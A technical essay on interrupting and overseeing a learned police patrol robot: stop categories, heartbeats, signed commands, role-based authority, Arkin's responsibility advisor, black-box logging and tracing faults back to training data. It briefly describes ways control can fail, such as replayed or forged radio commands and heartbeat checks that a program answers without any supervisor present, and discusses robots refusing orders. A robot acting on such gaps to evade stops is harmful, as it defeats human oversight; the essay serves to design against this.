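The supervisor needs more than one way to interrupt a patrol robot, however well the maker has trained it to accept interruption. A robot that has misjudged a queue only needs to stand still for a few seconds, but one with a smoking battery must lose power at once. If the control station has a single button for both cases, the supervisor will either press it too rarely or make the robot fall to the pavement unnecessarily.

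### Seven kinds of override

| Override | What the patrol robot does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | stands still with its motors on and keeps its task | a queue, a passer-by with a question |
| Controlled stop | stands still, sits, then switches its motors off | a camera fault, an officer who needs to handle the robot |
| Power cut | loses all motor power at once | a battery fire, a robot lying on its side with its legs still moving |
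| Takeover | follows a person's steering | a blocked pavement that the policy can't get round |
| Changed limits | carries on with a new speed, distance or area | rain, a crowd leaving a stadium |
| Withdrawn task | drops its order and waits for another | a mistaken or outdated order |
| Fleet-wide stop | makes a controlled stop together with all the others | a faulty software update, an intruder in the control station |

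Existing robots have some of this range. *Basic Driver Usage*, a guide to driver software for the four-legged robot Spot, lists a command that ends the current movement and another that also locks the robot until someone allows motion again. A gentler emergency stop makes Spot sit, and a hard one cuts motor power, after which the robot may collapse. The lock is important for a robot that plans its own route, because without it the patrol robot's task planner could send the next waypoint a second after the supervisor's stop command, and the robot would walk off again.

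A takeover needs a clear handover. Boston Dynamics' robot Spot uses a "lease", which lets only one program control it at a time. A second program can take the lease by force, but according to the company's *Lease Service*, only a human who knows what they are taking control from should do this. The patrol robot should therefore pause before a takeover and show the supervisor its last few seconds of video, because the supervisor might otherwise start steering just as the robot is stepping round a child.

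Stopping the whole fleet unavoidably risks leaving one of the four robots in the middle of a crossing, because the policy that would walk it to the kerb may be the reason for the stop.

### The three stop categories

Engineers classify stops using IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which IEC (2021) last amended in September 2021. It defines three categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them:

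- Category 0 removes power immediately, so the machine stops in an uncontrolled way.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The patrol robot's power cut, controlled stop and pause are category 0, 1 and 2 stops, respectively. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so a pause doesn't qualify. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, uses category 1 for the red emergency button. When a light curtain detects a person, the arm makes a category 2 stop, and Universal Robots allows it to resume automatically.

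In a factory, a category 0 stop has the great advantage that almost nothing has to work for it to succeed. No software has to plan a movement, and many arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. A heavy machine can still keep moving for a while, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people away until it has stopped.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

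A legged robot needs its motors running to stay upright. Boston Dynamics warns in *Robot Services* that an abrupt power cut will make Spot drop, and encourages programmers to make it sit first. Humanoids have further to fall. Prather and Keller (2025) put the average current model at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. If such a robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres a second. A drone that loses power 30 metres up falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at about 24 metres a second, ignoring air resistance.

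The safe state therefore depends on the type of robot:

| Robot | After a power cut | Safe state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | rolls to a halt | stands with its brakes on | may block an exit |
| Four-legged robot | drops on the spot | sits with its motors off | needs time and clear ground beneath it |
| Humanoid | falls, perhaps onto someone | sits or crouches | may need extra steps to regain balance |
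| Drone | falls | lands away from people | needs a landing place and enough battery |
| Driverless patrol car | coasts in its lane | stands at the roadside | has to keep driving to get there |
| Armed robot | depends on its body | weapon locked, body in its own safe state | the lock must work even if the body fails |

Safety standards do not yet adequately cover robots that balance. Many require that stopping a robot create no new hazard, but Prather and Keller point out that a walking humanoid may have to take another step or swing part of its body to avoid falling, and this movement can hit someone.

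The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, doesn't solve this problem. According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The standard's method of rating safety functions also suits balance poorly. Prather and Keller explain that it typically requires the most critical functions to reach "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That measure makes sense for a relay that wears out, but a humanoid can slip on wet leaves while all its parts work perfectly. Prather and Keller would therefore rather measure how often a humanoid keeps its balance in a given situation. When they wrote, no standard test for this existed.

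The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, including four-legged ones. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. The standard should therefore appear around mid-2028, and is now a committee draft. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and gives military robots as an example of machines used elsewhere. The standard would therefore cover the patrol robot inside a fenced warehouse but not outside the gate.

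ISO refers makers of robots for other places to standards such as ISO 13482, on personal care robots. The proposed revision of that standard covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Prather and Keller also mention ISO 4448-1, a technical report on robots that use pavements, which explicitly includes legged ones. It proposes a "shy distance" that a robot should keep from bystanders, but it is mainly about picking up and dropping off goods and people at the kerb. So for several years, a police force will have to put its own stopping requirements into the contract.

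### What a remote person can stop in time

Suppose the patrol robot is walking at its full 1.5 metres a second on wet paving, where it can brake at 1.5 metres per second every second. A child runs out ahead of it. The supervisor, who happens to be watching that robot's video, needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the radio link takes another 0.3. The robot covers

1.5 × (1.5 + 0.3) + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 2.7 + 0.75 = 3.45 metres

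before it stands still. An onboard check that reacts in 0.1 seconds needs only

1.5 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.90 metres

Braking takes the same 75 centimetres in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the delay. A better radio wouldn't help much, because the remote stop would still take 3 metres with no link delay. To stop within one metre on a supervisor's command, the robot would have to walk at about 0.5 metres a second, a third of its normal speed.

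People moving towards the robot need more clearance. If a pedestrian walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by about 7.4 metres from when the danger appears to when the robot stops. With the onboard check, the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres.

So the force can leave a decision to a remote person only if the robot can wait for the answer, or if the problem becomes visible at least several seconds ahead. A remote person can decide whether to cross the street, enter a courtyard or abandon a patrol, because the robot can stand at the kerb until they answer. The checking layer has to handle sudden hazards alone, such as a child, a dog or an opening car door, and the supervisor controls how it does so by setting the minimum distance and the top speed in advance. Industrial practice follows the same principle. *Robot stopping functions*, from a robot safety manual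 on ManualsLib, calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" that must not replace other safeguards.

### When contact is lost

A robot that has lost contact with the control station can't receive a stop command, so it has to detect the loss itself. The station sends it a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If none arrives within a time limit, the robot acts as if someone had ordered a stop.

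Spot's version also checks that messages travel in both directions. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the robot sends a number, and the control program must return it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer. This check detects a link that has failed in one direction, but it proves only that a program is running at the other end. The program will keep replying correctly even when the supervisor is out of the room.

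The time limit is adjustable and can be long. Boston Dynamics allows up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, for Spot's main heartbeat. Since software version 3.3, Spot can also operate without the heartbeat service. The contract should fix the limit and require the supplier to prevent the robot from walking without a heartbeat.

A short limit on missing heartbeats causes false stops. Suppose the station sends ten heartbeats a second and the radio loses 5 per cent of them at random. If each robot reacts after three missing heartbeats in a row, four robots will react about 137 times in total in an eight-hour shift. If each waits for five, the total falls to about once every three shifts. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for example when a robot walks behind a building, so the true number will be higher.

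The robot can reduce the cost of false alarms by reacting in stages. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which Spot records an event after 10 seconds of silence, starts walking back after 15, switches off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. These times would be much too long for the patrol robot, which could walk 22.5 metres along a busy pavement before it turned round. It might instead do the following:

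1. After 0.5 seconds, it slows to 0.5 metres a second.
2. After 2 seconds, it stands still.
3. After 20 seconds, it walks back along its own path for at most 20 metres, to where it last had contact.
4. If contact is still missing, it sits, switches off its motors and displays a telephone number.

The robot then travels just under 2 metres between losing contact and stopping, even on wet paving, compared with 3.75 metres if it stayed at full speed for the first two seconds. For the purposes of the EU's Machinery Regulation, its supervisory function would then count as "off" after two seconds without contact.

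Halting is the right first response on a pavement, where a stationary robot does little harm. But a robot that halts in an underpass may never regain contact, which is a reason to let it walk back. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that this can make Spot walk unexpected distances by itself. The service's distance limit applies to the straight line from the robot's current position, so on a winding route the robot can walk much further than the limit. The patrol robot's 20-metre limit should be measured along the path, and the robot should stop at any kerb, because the supervisor approved one crossing and not the return.

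Finishing the task after losing contact makes sense only where stopping is more dangerous than carrying on. A patrol robot halfway over a crossing should continue to the kerb, and a drone above a crowd should fly clear before it lands. For armies, the risk of jamming may also justify finishing a reconnaissance flight. That risk is a much weaker reason to finish an attack that nobody can call off, so an armed robot that loses contact should at least lock its weapon.

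### A stop path outside the policy

The stop command should not pass through the learned policy or the computer that runs it. A policy can respond wrongly to an unusual input, and its computer can freeze when overloaded. In either case, the robot would fail to stop when the supervisor most needed it to.

In the patrol robot, the stop signal goes from a dedicated radio receiver to the checking layer's processor, and then to the motor controller. A timer in the motor controller also makes the robot stand still if no approved command arrives for 0.2 seconds, so the robot stops if the layers above crash.

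A legged robot's stop can't be as independent as a factory arm's, because something has to keep the robot upright while it stops. Here, the motor controller's written balance calculation does this. If that fails too, the controller can still apply the damping term of its joint formula alone. The legs then resist movement without holding a position, and the robot sinks to the ground more slowly than it would after a power cut. Damping requires only working motors and joint sensors.

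The stop path also has to withstand interference and attack. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, lists radio interference among the causes of robot control faults and notes that safety functions face stricter design and testing requirements than other controls. Each command should carry a digital signature, a serial number and the time to protect against forged orders. Without the serial number and time, an attacker could record a genuine "walk on" command and send it again the next day. Flipping the digits of a number, as Spot's heartbeat does, doesn't protect against forged orders, because anyone who knows the rule can do it. Boston Dynamics instead relies on user accounts, described in its *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), and encrypted connections to trusted endpoints, described in its *Robot Connectivity in Complex Environments*.

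A reasonable compromise is to require signatures for all radio commands, including stops, and to put a physical stop button on the robot's back that anyone standing next to it can press. A forged stop does less harm than a forged order to walk, but if the robots accepted unsigned stops, one person with a radio could stop every robot in the city. Some people will press the button as a joke, and the force will have to accept that because someone trapped behind the robot may need it.

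Less obvious commands can also stop a robot. When a program changes Spot's heartbeat configuration, the robot behaves as if it had received a power cut. Anyone with permission to change that setting can therefore make the robot collapse, so the patrol robot should accept such changes only while it is sitting.

### Who may order what

Authentication establishes who is giving an order, and a role determines which orders that person may give. Each officer should log in under their own name, because a shared station password would make every order anonymous. The force might assign these powers:

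| Person | Alone | Only with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone beside the robot | press the stop button | nothing |
| Supervisor | pause, stop, take over, tighten limits, approve a crossing | loosen a limit, with the sergeant |
| Duty sergeant | give or withdraw a patrol order, stop the fleet | loosen a limit, with the supervisor |
| Technician | move the robot while it is out of service | install software, with the sergeant |
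| Named person at the maker | nothing | disable the robot for unlawful use, with the force's outside oversight body |

The rules in the table make it easier to restrict the robot than to lift a restriction. One person can always stop it or slow it down, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 15 metres for every ten seconds spent waiting for a colleague's approval. Orders need two people's approval if they increase the danger and can wait. This works only if the two people act separately, because one person can supply both approvals if the sergeant has left a session open at the supervisor's desk.

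Conflicting orders need fixed priorities. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, states the usual industrial rules: a stop takes priority over a start, a category 0 stop, which cuts power, takes priority over other stops, and a reset must not create a hazard. Giving category 0 priority is a problem for a legged robot, because cutting power while it is sitting down for a controlled stop makes it fall. The patrol robot's power cut should therefore have a separate, covered switch, so that a supervisor who hits the stop button twice in a panic doesn't make the robot fall.

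When limits conflict, the strictest one should apply. If the supervisor has set a speed limit of 0.75 metres a second because of rain and the sergeant's patrol order allows 1.5, the robot walks at 0.75. Rank is a poor guide for choosing between conflicting destinations, since a senior officer may not know what is in front of the robot. It is safer for one person to hold control at a time, as with Spot's lease, while others can stop the robot or ask for control. After a stop, only the person who ordered it or the duty sergeant should be able to release the robot.

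### Arkin's responsibility advisor

When somebody loosens a limit, the force needs to know afterwards who accepted the risk. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed a program for this, the responsibility advisor, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. The advisor works alongside Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks forbidden attacks by an armed robot.

Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them. The operator then selects a mission that a commander has already screened. The program shows each obligation to use force in plain language, one at a time, with relevant past cases, and the operator must acknowledge each obligation. Next, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

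During the mission, the operator can override the governor. One person can forbid an attack without giving a reason, but permitting an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who must each send a separate message in the right order. The program first lists every rule the attack would break, and the operator has to check off each one. It then notifies higher authorities and legal counsel, and it keeps displaying violations while the override is in force. Arkin and colleagues expect operators to think harder before overriding if they know these notifications will be sent.

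The design by Arkin and colleagues needs one correction. It combines the governor's setting and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the governor permits an attack, the operator can override it to prevent the shot. But if a civilian then appears and the governor changes its own setting to "do not fire", the formula, taken literally, reverses that too, and the weapon can fire. Elsewhere in the paper, the operator sets the permission directly to "false". This is the safe version, because a stop command should always withhold permission, whatever the software has decided.

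The same procedure suits an unarmed robot. Suppose a child is missing and the supervisor wants the patrol robot to search a school yard on the force's list of forbidden places. The screen shows the limit and the reason for it. The supervisor enters a justification, and the sergeant confirms it from another device. The robot may then enter the yard for ten minutes, after which the limit returns automatically. The force's oversight body receives a notice at once, and the log records both names with the order.

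The evidence for the advisor is thin. In the feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Researchers were still studying whether it makes real operators more careful. An operator who must click through a dozen screens before every shift will probably stop reading them, so the patrol robot should ask for confirmation only when a limit changes.

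Whether such acceptance is fair is also disputed. Arkin and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does, and Andreas Matthias, who argues that the operator of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour. Arkin and colleagues answer that people can inspect every rule in the governor, and that no rule changes during a mission. This is convincing for written rules, but they expressly exclude learning robots from their claim that a robot's beliefs can be inspected. A sergeant who opens the school yard to a robot can fairly answer for the robot being there. If the robot's learned policy then leads it to knock over a bicycle in a way nobody could foresee, the signature on the screen is a poor reason to blame the sergeant, and the force and the maker should answer for it.

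### The problem of unlawful orders

Making a robot easier to command also makes it easier to misuse. A human officer can refuse an unlawful order, and a commander who wants 40 officers to break the law has to persuade most of them. With 40 robots, the commander has to persuade only the ten people who supervise them, or fewer if one station can send orders to the whole fleet.

Arkin and colleagues hold that an autonomous weapon should refuse unethical orders, just as soldiers are required to obey only lawful ones. To do this, the robot needs rules it can check. The patrol robot can refuse any type of order outside its approved purpose, such as crowd control, any destination on the forbidden list and any request to follow a particular person. The checking layer should apply these rules to the structured order rather than leave the decision to a language model, because a written rule gives the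 same answer every time. Qin and colleagues cite a benchmark of robot planning, SafeAgentBench, in which even the most cautious system rejected only 10 per cent of hazardous tasks, though newer models may do better.

Such rules can't detect an order that is unlawful because of its purpose. A commander may tell a robot to "patrol the north side of the square from two until six" as a routine patrol on Tuesday, then give the same order on Friday with the aim of recording who attends a political meeting. The robot receives the same coordinates and times on both days. Rules strict enough to exclude the second order would also exclude most ordinary patrols.

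A robot that can refuse orders may misjudge a lawful one, such as an order to bring a loudspeaker to a flooded street. Refusal should therefore only ever mean that the robot does less, and it should never apply to an order to stop. Someone also has to be able to correct bad rules, and whoever can do that can also remove good ones. Arkin and colleagues allow two people to override even the laws of war in an extreme emergency, but add that it may be wiser to leave this option out, so that the robot can err only by not firing. A police force can leave out the override for a few limits, such as the ban on deliberately touching people, and let its governing body, not its commanders, change the list of permitted orders, so that two officers who agree to break the law can't override every limit.

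A record of orders is the remaining safeguard against improper orders that no rule can catch. If every patrol order includes the issuing officer's name and a stated reason, an outside reviewer can notice that the robot stood opposite the same meeting hall on six Fridays in a row and ask the officer to explain. The record will not prevent the first such order, and it will deter the commander only if people outside the chain of command can read it.

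## What to record, from training data to motor commands

A record of orders can expose a commander who misuses a robot, but most investigations will begin with an accident. Suppose that at 14:32:10 the patrol robot, walking along the north side of the station, starts to veer left into the ramp of an underground car park, although nobody has told it to turn. Three seconds later it is in the path of a cyclist coming up the ramp. The cyclist brakes, falls and breaks a wrist, though the robot touches no one. After another second the checking layer stops the robot because it has reached its limit of two metres off the ordered route.

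### The fields of the log

The maker can derive most of the log's fields from the questions that an investigator will ask:

| Question | Fields in the log | In the car-park case |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered this? | order number, officer, stated reason, route, limits, any withdrawal | a sergeant's order to patrol the north side until six |
| What did the robot sense? | camera frames, joint readings, estimated position and its likely error | clear images of the ramp, position correct to 0.3 m |
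| What did the policy propose? | waypoint received, proposed speed, direction and footholds | 40 proposals, nearly all to the left of a waypoint straight ahead |
| What did the checking layer change? | proposal, command sent on, rule applied, measured value | nothing until the two-metre limit, then "stand still" |
| What did the motors do? | commands received, joint angles and speeds | followed each command |
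| Which software ran? | fingerprints of the policy, planner, checking layer and motor controller | policy version 7, installed nine days earlier |
| Could a person have intervened? | who had control, what their screen showed, measured radio delay, waiting requests | one supervisor in control, with another robot's video on the screen |

A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The record of the commands the motors received has to come from the motor controller, so that it includes any that bypassed the checking layer.

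Some working robots already keep records of this kind. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset from a mobile robot's shifts, gives each dispatch event an identifier, a time, a type, a description of what changed and, where applicable, an operation number. That number links the event to a job, as the order number does for the patrol robot. The dataset includes a raw and a cleaned table of the robot's states. A police force should keep the raw version too, since cleaning can remove an odd reading that explains an accident.

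The checking layer needs especially detailed records. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a robot's recorder should store the internal states of its ethical governor, so that an investigator can discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This works for a layer of written rules, because an entry such as "route limit, 2.0 m, proposal replaced by stand still" gives the real reason for the stop. The recorder can't log a comparable reason for the learned policy's 40 proposals that led to the stop.

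### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent of the flight data recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The recorder stores one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, another with the number of stored entries, and a long series of operational data entries. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

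The draft's default rates are too slow for a patrol robot. It suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, in which the robot walks 3 metres, and a camera image every ten seconds, in which it walks 15 metres. The veer into the ramp would produce two or three motor entries and probably no picture. The draft also makes almost every operational field optional, apart from times and a checksum. It has a field for a command but none for the person who gave it. The software version is an optional item in the single record about the robot, even though it changes with every update. Makers could record the person and the software version in the fields that the draft leaves free, but each would do it differently, which would defeat the standard's purpose of providing a common format.

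Timestamps alone are not enough to establish the order of log entries. The draft's example log mistakenly gives the commands "Halt" and "Run" the same time, although seven other entries lie between them. A faulty clock could cause the same error in a real log, but a serial number on each entry would preserve the order.

The standard IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2022) lists as active, covers transparency more broadly. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft, which defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For investigators of robot accidents, the levels build on each other:

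| Level | What the robot or its maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 1 | a device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | the same in an existing standard format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | the reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | tools for visualising the log as well |

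One reason to aim for a high level is that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Level 3 was already hard to meet in 2021, because robots in general had no standard log format. IEEE Spectrum notes that cars have had a recorder standard, IEEE 1616, since 2004.

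Level 4 is hard to apply to learning robots. A maker could claim it by logging the reasons of a hand-written task planner, even if the policy that controls the robot's movements produces none. In the car-park case, the planner chose the right waypoint, but the policy that made the turn produced no reasons. The contract should therefore state which layers must log their reasons. It should also specify the group and the level, because under the draft a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Level 1 for users is a manual, so a robot with no recorder would comply if it had one.

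### What staged accidents have shown

The research project RoboTIPS has tested the ethical black box in mock investigations. In July 2022, after a pilot in April, volunteers acted out an accident involving a Pepper care robot, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it from the scene, the witnesses and the log. In June 2023, investigators worked out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved in a scenario that included a software virus.

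A third trial, from February 2024, is more informative because part of the recording failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two warehouse workers, one wearing a powered exoskeleton. The two get into a scuffle and the other man falls. Later the wearer, working alone, drops a box on his own face. The recorder stored 12 values a second, but a fault on the day kept it from capturing any data from the muscle sensors.

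The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague, but the investigators couldn't be confident of this without the muscle data. They were much more confident about the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero as the wearer fell, which suggested a power failure. The organisers had in fact disconnected the power on purpose. But a broken recorder could also have written zeros, so the investigators recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working.

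The investigators also found the log hard to read and asked for a way to plot or replay it. They wished they had read it before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that data logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

The accounts do not mention a comparison team that worked without a log, so it is hard to say how much the recorder helped. In the Pepper trial, the robot followed a predefined behaviour, so the trial could not test whether investigators can trace a fault in a learned policy.

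### Storage for an eight-hour shift

A shift lasts 28,800 seconds. The patrol robot records 40 channels of motor data: the angle, speed and commanded torque of each of its twelve joints, three angles for the body's posture, and the battery voltage. At 500 readings a second and 4 bytes per value, this makes

500 × 40 × 4 × 28,800 = 2.3 billion bytes, or 2.3 GB

| Data | Rate | One shift | Six months of daily shifts |
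|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 500 readings a second, 160 bytes each | 2.3 GB | 0.4 TB |
| Policy decisions | 10 a second, 2 kB each | 0.6 GB | 0.1 TB |
| Four cameras | 4 Mbit/s each | 57.6 GB | 10.5 TB |
| Total | | 60.5 GB | 11 TB |

Without video, six months of records take up about 0.5 TB, which fits on a cheap drive. Keeping commands and movements for 18 months and video for 30 days, as the force's specification sets out, takes about 3.3 TB per robot.

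These figures depend on heavy compression. *Boxi* (2025), a sensor rig for robotics research, stores mostly raw data and produces about 25 GB in ten minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would take up 1.2 TB, about 20 times as much as the patrol robot's shift.

A recorder can save space by storing video only around certain events. If it kept one minute for each of 20 events in a shift, the video would shrink from 57.6 to 2.4 GB. But someone must decide in advance what counts as an event. In the car-park case, the blocked proposal would have triggered the recorder, and half a minute of earlier video would have shown the veer. If the robot had veered only 1.8 metres, it would have broken no limit and touched no one. The cyclist might still have fallen, but the recorder would have saved no video. A trigger based on the robot's own cameras also fails whenever the cameras miss the person,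 which is when investigators need the video most.

Event-triggered recording also leaves out the periods when nothing goes wrong. To find out whether version 7 veers at every ramp or did so only once, engineers need video of all the ramps the robot passed safely.

Continuous recording fills up storage, so recorders keep only the most recent data. An aircraft recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours and a car's as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). That is enough after a crash, when someone retrieves the recorder at once, but the data will have been overwritten by the time a complaint arrives three weeks later. Continuous video also captures every passer-by.

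The patrol robot should record motor data and decisions continuously, because they take little space, and keep continuous video for 30 days. It also needs a small store of uncompressed images. If the policy shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels before using it, keeping all of these exact inputs would take 173 GB a shift, but the last ten minutes would take only 3.6 GB. The robot can continually overwrite older images and save the last ten minutes when a trigger fires or the supervisor presses a button.

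### Replaying a decision

Engineers can feed the saved images into version 7 and see whether it veers again. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that its developers want replay tools for their own use, because supervising a live robot is too stressful to leave much attention for analysis. The paper recommends recording the sensor data, ideally without loss, along with the states of the behaviour software and the controller. Its examples of replay tools include a slider for moving through time and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture.

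A replay may still produce a different movement. Compressed video differs slightly from the images that the policy received. Many policies also use information from earlier moments, so a replay that starts at 14:32:10 with an empty memory doesn't reproduce the original conditions. Some policies generate each movement from random numbers. Even with identical inputs, a different processor may round its calculations differently, which can change the movement when the policy is almost evenly balanced between going left and straight on. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports a similar problem with software agents, which can take different steps when given the same request again.

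The log should therefore also contain the policy's memory, the starting value of its random-number generator, and the exact frame used for each proposal. If engineers can't recover one of these, they can replay the scene 100 times with different random numbers and report how often the robot veers. A result of 83 in 100 is evidence that version 7 tends to veer at this ramp, but it doesn't show that any of the replays repeated the robot's calculation from that afternoon.

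Replay also becomes less informative once the replayed policy acts differently from the recorded one. If it steps to the right where the robot originally went straight, the recording doesn't contain the images the robot would have seen from its new position. Engineers then need a simulator, which models streets and people inaccurately.

### Records that only learning robots need

Since a learned policy contains no faulty line of code to find, the audit trail has to continue back into its training. The maker needs to keep these records:

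- **Data sources:** who made each recording, where, when and with which robot, and why engineers included, edited or removed it.
- **Training runs:** the starting model, the list of recordings, the reward, the code version, the random numbers used and the test results.
- **Human corrections:** each takeover and the seconds before it, the supervisor, and the label that the training program gave it.
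- **Fingerprints:** one for every model file and every set of training data.
- **Approvals:** who accepted the version for service, and on the basis of which tests.
- **Fleet updates:** when each robot started to use the version.

The reasons for changing training data are easy to overlook. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that investigators may need to know about decisions to include or modify training data, as well as see the data itself. If engineers deleted recordings of cyclists because the images were blurred, nobody could discover this from the remaining recordings.

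The conditions during data collection are also worth recording. The control software in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) blocks recording until the robot, sensors and recording equipment meet set conditions, and its dashboard shows the state of the cameras, the remote steering and the emergency stop. With records like these, an investigator could rule out a loose camera as the source of bad training data.

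For fleet updates, the robot should compute the fingerprint from the file it has loaded. A server's list shows only what someone intended to install, and a robot that was out of radio range may still be running version 6. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, make the same distinction in their design for software agents, which records the model requested and the model used in separate fields. Their format also ties each result to a named owner and, optionally, human reviewers. They do not report any use of the design in operation, and they warn that a signature on a record does not prove that the record is complete or true.

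### Tracing the wrong turn

The investigators should first rule out the other layers, because an error can start in one and cause harm through another. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner then pulled over instead of staying put. In the car-park case, the waypoint was straight ahead, the position estimate was good and the motors followed their commands, which leaves only the policy to examine.

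The fingerprint in the log identifies version 7. In 100 replays of the same images, version 6 never veers and version 7 veers 83 times, so the change between the two versions probably introduced the fault. According to the training records, version 7 came from version 6 and three new batches of recordings, made in March, April and May.

Winfield and Winkle's team recommend a method called why-because analysis, in which investigators test each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have occurred without it. For training data, the maker can actually run this test by retraining the policy without one batch. Because training involves chance, the maker should repeat each retraining several times. Suppose 9 of 10 policies trained on the March, April and May batches veer at the ramp. Without March or without April, 8 or 9 of 10 still veer, but without May only 1 of 10 does. This is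 strong evidence that the May batch contributed, though it takes 40 training runs to get. The May recordings may still have had this effect only in combination with older data.

Finding the responsible recordings within the May batch is harder. Retraining once for each of several thousand recordings would cost too much, so engineers estimate the effect with influence functions. *TUCO* (2026) gives the usual formula for how much a measure *f* of the policy's behaviour changes if a recording *z* counts slightly more in training:

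influence of *z* on *f* = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ∇ℓ(*z*) is the rate at which the policy's error on that recording changes with the policy's parameters, ∇*f* is the same rate for the measure, and *H* is the curvature of the total training error around the trained parameters.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the angle at which it passes a ramp. Of 100 recordings, 90 go straight on and 10 veer 20 degrees to the left. Training that minimises half the average squared error gives the mean angle, 2 degrees. *H* is then 1, and the influence of a veering recording is 20 − 2 = 18 degrees per unit of weight. Each recording has a weight of 1/100, so the formula predicts that removing one veering recording would reduce the angle by 0.18 degrees, to 1.82, and retraining gives the same result. The estimate is less accurate for larger changes. If all ten are removed, the formula predicts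 an angle of 0.2 degrees, but retraining gives 0.

The estimate is much less reliable for a real policy. With a million parameters, *H* has a trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is often not the case for large networks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes another difficulty. Training scores a policy on each predicted action, but success on the street depends on a long sequence of predictions, and nobody has labelled the right action for each moment. The veer alone consisted of 40 proposals. *CUPID* (2025) still uses influence functions to choose which individual robot demonstrations to train on, where a poor estimate does less harm than in a case about who caused an injury.

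From this point, the tracing is guesswork. Suppose the 12 top-ranked recordings all show a robot entering its depot by a ramp. The policy may have learned to treat ramps as the way home, but people can find something in common among almost any 12 recordings. The maker should retrain the policy without those 12, then separately without 12 others chosen at random from the same batch, and compare the results. If only the first removal stops the veering, the recordings contributed to it, but the explanation about ramps is still a hypothesis.

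A policy built on another company's model may have a shorter audit trail. The patrol robot's maker can record the fingerprint of the model it started from, but if that model already had the fault, only the other company can trace it further back.

### Explanations and internal states

A vision-language-action model's explanation of why the robot turned need not give the real cause. If the explanation is that the robot was avoiding a pedestrian, engineers can erase the pedestrian from the images and replay the scene. If the robot still turns, the explanation was wrong. The 2021 account of IEEE 7001 also warns that a system's own interpretation of events can introduce errors, and cites research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

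Researchers have started to look for causes inside these models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a Berkeley team found internal directions for concepts such as speed and direction, and changed a model's behaviour by strengthening them while it ran. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) showed that a simple linear formula can extract information about the robot's state and actions from a model's internal values, though results vary by model, dataset and feature.

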